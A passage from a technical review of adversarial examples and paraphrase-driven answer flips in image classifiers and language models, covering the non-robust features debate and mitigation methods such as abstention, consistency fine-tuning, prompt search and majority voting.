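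Ford and colleagues tested this on several classifiers by finding the noise level at which each image was misclassified 1% of the time, then searching for the nearest error. Most results were close to the linear prediction. For one panda photograph, noise changed the label to "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so a distance estimated from the rate of one particular error can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error.

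A low flip rate under ordinary changes therefore doesn't rule out an error very close to the original input. A model that gives the same answer to 99% of random rewordings may still be easy to mislead with one found by deliberate search. The formula can't give a figure for text, however, because paraphrases don't spread out evenly in every direction as this noise does.

Ordinary changes to an input can sometimes overturn a confident label, even when nobody has searched for a change that would. Ford and colleagues show a noisy picture that a classifier labeled "space shuttle" with 99% confidence. After standard image compression, the classifier labeled it "submarine" with 52% confidence. On images with that type of noise, compression cut the classifier's accuracy from 57% to 10%. A fall that large suggests that compression had a systematic effect, like the prompt format that may have pushed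 most answers towards one label.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared ordinary test errors with adversarial errors on an artificial image task where the correct boundary between the labels was known. Most ordinary test errors were close to that boundary, on images that were also harder for people. Adversarial errors were almost everywhere, including on easy images. When the search for adversarial examples was limited to images the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest were near the correct boundary.

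This result gives some support to the near-tie explanation, because a paraphrase is also a text that someone might naturally write. The support is indirect, since a question can have a narrow margin for one model without being near the correct boundary, where questions are hard in themselves.

### Non-robust features

A different account says that models have these weaknesses because the patterns involved are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any number computed from the input, such as how furry an animal in a picture is. With labels *y* coded as +1 for cat and −1 for dog, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ to each image:

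$$\text{usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\,\big]$$

Suppose a large-scale shape feature has a usefulness of 0.9, and a small change to the pixels can lower it by at most 0.1, to 0.8, so it stays useful. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.3, but a small change can lower it by 1.0, to −0.7, so that it points to the wrong label. The texture is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a model will use both features.

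In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image until a trained network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as correct. To a person, the new training set consisted of mislabeled pictures. They trained new networks on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of small picture) | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
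|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. If every altered cat has the label "dog", a network that learned from the visible shapes would call real cats dogs and score close to zero. Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come mostly from the tiny alterations, which contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of dogs.

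In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect in a later replication. Accuracy under attack was 61.6% for a network trained directly to resist the changes and 2.0% for one trained on the rebuilt images.

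### The published replies

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the work. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), several commenters reproduced parts of the experiments, so the debate was mostly about what the results meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the alterations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh trained a simple classifier on the altered images using only features that small changes cannot reverse. With random wrong labels, the classifier scored 23.5% on real images, well above chance, so part of the 63.3% may come from such traces. With fixed wrong labels, it scored 6.8%, below chance, so such traces do not explain the 43.7% result.

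Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that do not depend on shared features. Nakkiran searched for changes that made one network wrong while ten others, trained on the same data, stayed right. These changes succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time but gave the same wrong label on a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary search. Networks trained on the resulting mislabeled images scored 2.5% on real ones, so they had learned nothing useful from the changes.

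Nakkiran also trained a network to tell noisy black images from noisy white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task could tolerate changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but changes of 0.01 flipped almost every answer from the network, which had memorized the wrong labels. So some adversarial examples are faults of a particular network.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the surprising result does not require altered pictures. Wallace labeled ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures with a partly trained network and kept only the 18,768 that it labeled wrongly. A new network trained on these mislabeled pictures scored 49.7% on the real test set. The wrong labels carried information about the first network, such as its tendency to label green pictures "frog".

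Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this also passes on useful features, as their own experiment did. They added that labels from a trained network can't be sufficient alone, because Nakkiran's images also had such labels and models trained on them learned nothing useful. They also said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, only that removing faults from models would not be enough. They contrast their account with an older view in which brittleness is a defect of the model, caused for example by "poor margins".

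Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later disputed how real the features are in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on images containing only non-robust features, using four training methods, three of them without labels. They then divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy from ordinary images under the same method. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. But most of the classifiers in question were trained with labels, so shortcuts specific to that kind of training can still cause their errors.

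*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these features may respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than patterns that mean nothing to people.

Crawford and colleagues measured how often each explanation applies. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial change also moved the copies' predictions. If it did, they attributed the error to a feature of the data, and if not, to a fault in the original network. For ordinarily trained networks, a sizable share of the errors from very small changes were faults, while larger changes mostly exploited features. Faults were also less stable when the image was altered. After a random crop, small rotation or color change, 95.1% of errors from an ordinary search kept the wrong label. Among errors built to affect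 only one network, 3.9% kept it and 85.7% returned to the correct label.

### Two predictions for language models

Under the non-robust features account, a language model learns to rely on a property of the wording that usually went with the right answer in its training data. Suppose that the correct option in reading-comprehension questions often repeats words from the passage, and that a model adds 3 logits to any option that does. An option saying that a company "purchased" a factory, as the passage does, leads by 2 logits, or 88% confidence. Replacing "purchased" with "bought", which is not in the passage, removes the 3 logits, so the option falls 1 logit behind and the answer flips. If ordinary shifts have a spread of 0.8 logits, a flip at that margin would not be expected under the near-tie explanation.

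| | Near-tie account | Non-robust features account |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin of flipped answers | Narrow | Narrow or wide |
| Size of the shifts | Similar across questions | Much larger where the feature matters |
| Direction of the shifts | Either way | Set by the feature |
| Models trained on similar data | May waver on different questions | Often flip on the same questions, in the same direction |

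Flip rates alone cannot distinguish the two accounts, because both predict more flips at narrow margins. A better test would be to choose the rewordings before seeing any answers, then record the logit margin before and after each rewording for every question, whether or not the answer flipped. Suppose 1,000 questions each have a margin of 4 logits, and rewording shifts the margin with a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. A flip would need a shift of five standard deviations, so we would expect practically no flips. If casual wording also lowered the chosen answer's logit by 5 on 3% of the questions, about 27 answers would flip.

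The next step would be to check whether those flips recur in other casual versions of the same questions. If casual wording caused them, the answers should flip nearly as often, whereas a near-tie with a margin of 0.2 would flip in only about 40% of new versions. Repeating the test on formal versions would show whether casual wording was the cause or whether those questions were sensitive to any change.

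Recent tests on text include parts of this measurement. In the French spelling tests, the shifts on questions where Qwen3's answer flipped were about the size expected from ordinary random shifts, which fits the near-tie account. The chest X-ray work by Sadanandan and Behzadan fits the features account better, because formal clinical wording pushed MedGemma towards "no". To count as a non-robust feature, formal wording would also have to be associated with "no" in the training data. One could check this by counting the answers there by style of wording.

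Hu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-32B comes closest to testing the contrast between aligned and random changes. Partly undoing a failed rewording's effect on the hidden state corrected far more errors than making a random change of the same size, so treating that effect as random noise would greatly underestimate its influence on the answer. But they tested only rewordings that had caused errors, which are the most likely to have moved the hidden state in a harmful direction.

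The comparison between models is less informative so far. The meaningless text that Zhang and colleagues put before questions affected different models in unrelated ways, which is consistent with near-ties or faults in individual models. But strings of random letters are unlikely to contain a pattern that predicted answers during training, so we wouldn't expect shared flips there even if the features account were right. Comparing models on formal and casual versions of questions would be a fairer test, because models trained on similar text could have learned the same association.

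## Attempts to reduce flips

An answer flips when the shift exceeds the margin. Developers can therefore reduce flips by withholding answers with narrow margins, by widening margins or by shrinking shifts. How well each method works is also evidence about what causes flips.

### Withholding uncertain answers

Withholding leaves the model as it is. In their PadChest test of chest X-ray questions, where entropy predicted flips well, Sadanandan and Behzadan let the model answer only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy. Besides cutting the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%, this lowered the error rate among the answers given from 8.6% to 3.3%. Withholding a random fifth would have left both rates about the same. On 861 questions, the rates correspond to roughly these counts:

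| | Answering every question | Answering the most certain 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 787 | 666 |
| Wrong answers given | 74 | 23 |
| Answers that flip under some paraphrase | 104 | 39 |

The model withheld 172 answers, of which 51 were wrong and 121 were right. The benefit shrinks as the threshold tightens. Bringing the error rate down to 5% required withholding about 99 answers, of which 36 were wrong, but only about 15 of the next 73 were wrong. The withheld questions still need answers, and Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest an ordinary reading by a radiologist or a second reader. They also advise resetting the threshold at each hospital.

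The remaining 39 flips came from answers with fairly low entropy. A much stricter threshold removed most of these too, but the model then left about four in five questions unanswered.

A measure of uncertainty that needed more compute did worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the probabilities of five separately fine-tuned copies of the model. At a 5% error rate, the copies could together answer only 23.8% of PadChest questions, compared with 88.5% for a single copy. The accuracy of the five copies ranged from 52% to 92%, and the weak ones made the combined result worse.

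### Training on pairs of wordings

The fine-tuning that cut this model's flip rate on PadChest from 74% to 13% used a method from *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*. LoRA keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains a small add-on, here equal to about 0.1% of the model's size. Each training example pairs a question with a paraphrase, and the training minimizes the sum of three terms:

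$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[D(P\,\|\,Q) + D(Q\,\|\,P)\big] - \log P(y) - \log Q(y)$$

*P* and *Q* are the yes/no probabilities under the two wordings, *y* is the correct answer, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With two answers, the first term simplifies to half the change in the probability of "yes" multiplied by the shift in logits. This term is 1.52 when the margin shifts from 2 to −2, but only 0.035 for a shift of the same size from 8 to 4. The training therefore penalizes shifts near a tie most heavily. The other two terms reward a wider margin in favor of the correct answer.

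A model trained only on the first term, for consistency, answered "yes" to every question, which made its shifts almost zero and its accuracy no better than chance.

Training with the full loss reduced the average shift on 158 MIMIC-CXR questions from 1.63 logits to 0.33, and flips fell from 23 questions to 7. If the margins had stayed the same, the approximation relating the flip rate to the average shift would predict about five flips. On a balanced set of 250 PadChest questions, the average shift fell from 1.08 to 0.35 and the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8%, compared with a predicted 4.4%. Smaller shifts can therefore account for the whole improvement, and there is no sign that wider margins helped. The PadChest margins may have narrowed, since flips fell proportionally less than the shifts did.

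The much higher starting rate of 74% comes from a different set of PadChest questions, where a question counted as flipped if any of about five paraphrases changed the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan call that set a "flip bank", so it may contain more unstable questions than usual. Accuracy on it rose from 78.7% to 91.4%, but accuracy on 196 MIMIC-CXR questions fell from 84.7% to 80.6%, a loss of about eight correct answers. The PadChest gain may depend on luck in training, because 91.4% is near the top of the range for the five copies.

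### Removing one cause of the shifts

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried turning off the internal feature that responds to formal clinical wording. This cut the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 10.8% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. In a second test, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. The share of answers that stayed the same without the image also fell, from 66.4% to 63.1%, which means the model relied slightly more on the image. The feature therefore causes some flips, but at least two thirds have other causes.

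Training worked best on layers 0 to 10, even though the feature is in layer 17. It reduced the average shift by 86%, compared with 80% for layers 15 to 19.

Another option is to rewrite every question into one fixed form before giving it to the model. Two wordings of the same question then become the same input, so the answer can't differ. This hides the model's sensitivity to wording without reducing it, because a different fixed form might have produced a different answer.

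### Training without correct answers

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) removed the need for labeled data. They gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct each question in 4 to 15 templates and treated an answer as correct if more than half of the templates produced it. They then trained the model to give that answer under every template. The training also moved the probabilities from templates with less confident or different answers towards those from the most confident templates in the majority.

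Averaged over 11 datasets, the chance that two templates gave the same answer rose by 11.6 points. The F1 score, a measure of correctness on which 100 is perfect, rose by 8.9 points. The results depended on whether the majority had been right to begin with:

| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (finishing a story) | 50.9 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 |
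| COPA (picking a cause or effect) | 81.5 | 90.7 | 81.7 | 90.8 |
| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 74.3 | 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 |
| WiC (comparing word meanings) | 85.0 | 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 |

On WiC the model became slightly more consistent and slightly less correct.

Training on the majority answer alone raised agreement by 11.7 points, so making the templates' probabilities match added nothing to agreement. An older method that makes templates match one another without choosing an answer lowered agreement by 0.4 points. A shared target answer therefore seems to matter more than matching probabilities. It can widen the margins of templates that already favor it and move the others towards it, but the agreement scores don't separate the two effects.

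### Conflicting updates during training

Training a model on many phrasings of the same examples can produce changes to its weights that partly cancel out. Sadrieh measured the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make to each weight) separately for each phrasing in Llama 3.2 1B. For 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings gave gradients with opposite signs, and averaging across phrasings made the gradient about a fifth smaller.

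Prompt-TIES, one of Sadrieh's two remedies, first drops the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradients. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the gradients in that direction. If three phrasings give gradients of +4, +2 and −3, the ordinary average is +1, while Prompt-TIES uses +3. The other remedy, Prompt-DARE, drops gradients at random instead of by size.

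Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. The tests mainly measured how much the score on a question varied across templates, counting only questions the model could solve under at least one template. Both methods roughly halved this variance in the two small models, which had 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. They gave no such advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, perhaps because Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, whose separate updates are hard to combine weight by weight. The larger models' scores also varied much less to begin with.

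Consistent answers were again sometimes wrong. Of six questions whose answers were especially unstable after ordinary training, Prompt-TIES made the model answer four the same way under all templates, but one of those four answers was wrong.

Two existing methods that directly target consistency transferred poorly. One penalizes differences in output probabilities between phrasings. In the Llama models, it reduced those differences on familiar tasks, but the advantage disappeared on new ones. The other makes the hidden states of different phrasings more similar. Sadrieh modified it to act on the end of the prompt, which separated questions by meaning far better, but variance did not improve and accuracy fell by 4.4 points in one of the two models tested. This is evidence against the idea that flips happen mainly because models give prompts with the same meaning very different hidden states,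 at least for models of this size.

### Choosing a steadier prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can still choose its instructions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had a language model repeatedly propose new prompts for clinical tasks, based on examples that the current prompt got wrong or that flipped. One version of the search kept the most accurate prompt. The other gave equal weight to accuracy and to a low flip rate across three paraphrases of the prompt. Each result is an average of three searches on 50 examples:

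| Task | Model | Accuracy, accuracy-only search | Accuracy, joint search | Flip rate, accuracy-only search | Flip rate, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the chart support the instruction? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% | 78.7% | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 63.3% | 52.7% | 30.9% | 3.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% | 64.7% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Is the response correct? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
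| | Llama-4 Maverick | 60.7% | 57.3% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% | 53.3% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Which type of multiple sclerosis? | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 84.0% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 76.7% | 68.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% | 88.0% | 17.1% | 15.6% |

The joint search lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine settings, but some reductions were smaller than the variation between searches. Accuracy fell in seven settings.

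The largest improvement was Llama-4 Maverick's on the first task, where its flip rate fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also fell, to 52.7%. A model that answers "yes" to every question never flips, and its accuracy equals the share of questions whose answer is "yes". If the two answers are about equally common in the test, such a model would score close to 52.7%. The joint search may therefore have found a prompt that makes the model give the same answer to most questions. Counting the "yes" answers under each prompt would show whether it did.

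High accuracy limits flips. If a model's answer to a question flips, the model must get at least one version of that question wrong. So if each question has *K* versions and overall accuracy is *A*, at most a share *K*(1 − *A*) of the questions can flip. With four versions and 95% accuracy, the limit is 20%. Ok and colleagues found that this limit alone does not explain why accurate models flip less when the options change order.

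### Voting over rewordings

A model can also answer several rewordings of a question and return the most common answer. Random shifts then partly cancel, but any lean that the rewordings share remains. Suppose a model answers five wordings of three questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Answers to five wordings | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest day | Jupiter | Jupiter 4, Saturn 1 | Right |
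| Densest planet | Earth | Earth 2, Mercury 3 | Wrong |
| Hottest planet | Venus | Mercury 5 | Wrong |

Voting corrected the one wrong answer to the first question, rejected two right answers to the second and kept a shared error on the third. Six of the 15 individual answers were right (40%), but only one of the three voted answers was (33%).

With two possible answers and independent errors, a majority vote over five wordings is correct 84% of the time if each wording is answered correctly 70% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is answered correctly 40% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, adding voters brings accuracy close to 100% only if each is right more than half the time. One model's answers to different wordings also share its training and gaps in knowledge, so their errors can be correlated. *Odds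 Law* (2026) calculates that *n* voters whose errors have a correlation of γ are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten rewordings are equivalent to 1.8 independent voters, and no number of rewordings is equivalent to more than two.

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) reports the best result for voting. Liu wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning for sorting questions by the type of answer they expect. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt. Two single prompts gave the same label 71% of the time on average, while two majority votes, each over ten prompts, agreed about 95% of the time. Voting also raised accuracy by about 9%. The 95% may be too high, because two random groups of ten from the same 20 prompts share five on average.

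Voting may help less on tasks where the model lacks the necessary knowledge. When Liu asked for truth ratings of political statements, exact accuracy was about 30% and varied little between prompts. Liu calls this "stubborn consistency" and warns that voting could reinforce such errors. The term overstates how stable the labels were, since pairs of prompts produced the same label for only 46% to 71% of statements.

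Other tests showed little or no gain in accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, its majority vote over paraphrases was less accurate than its original answers. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, voting over three differently worded prompts raised the accuracy of four models by 0.2 to 1.1 points on 30 test items, gains that could be due to chance. On 93 other items, the results were mixed. For one model, the three varied prompts cost more than twice as much as three identical ones.

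Voting helps strong models less because they have fewer errors it could fix. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), voting over eight samples of the same question raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for other models. The reasoning models had 3.6 to 5.2 points left to gain, compared with 9.8 to 15.6 for the others, so voting recovered roughly a quarter of the available improvement in both groups.

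A tester could accept an answer only when the model gives it for every version of the question. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) covers this rule for models that choose from a list, with the options in eight different orders. Among models built to reproduce the decision model Jev, 30.2% to 66.3% of the unanimous answers were correct.
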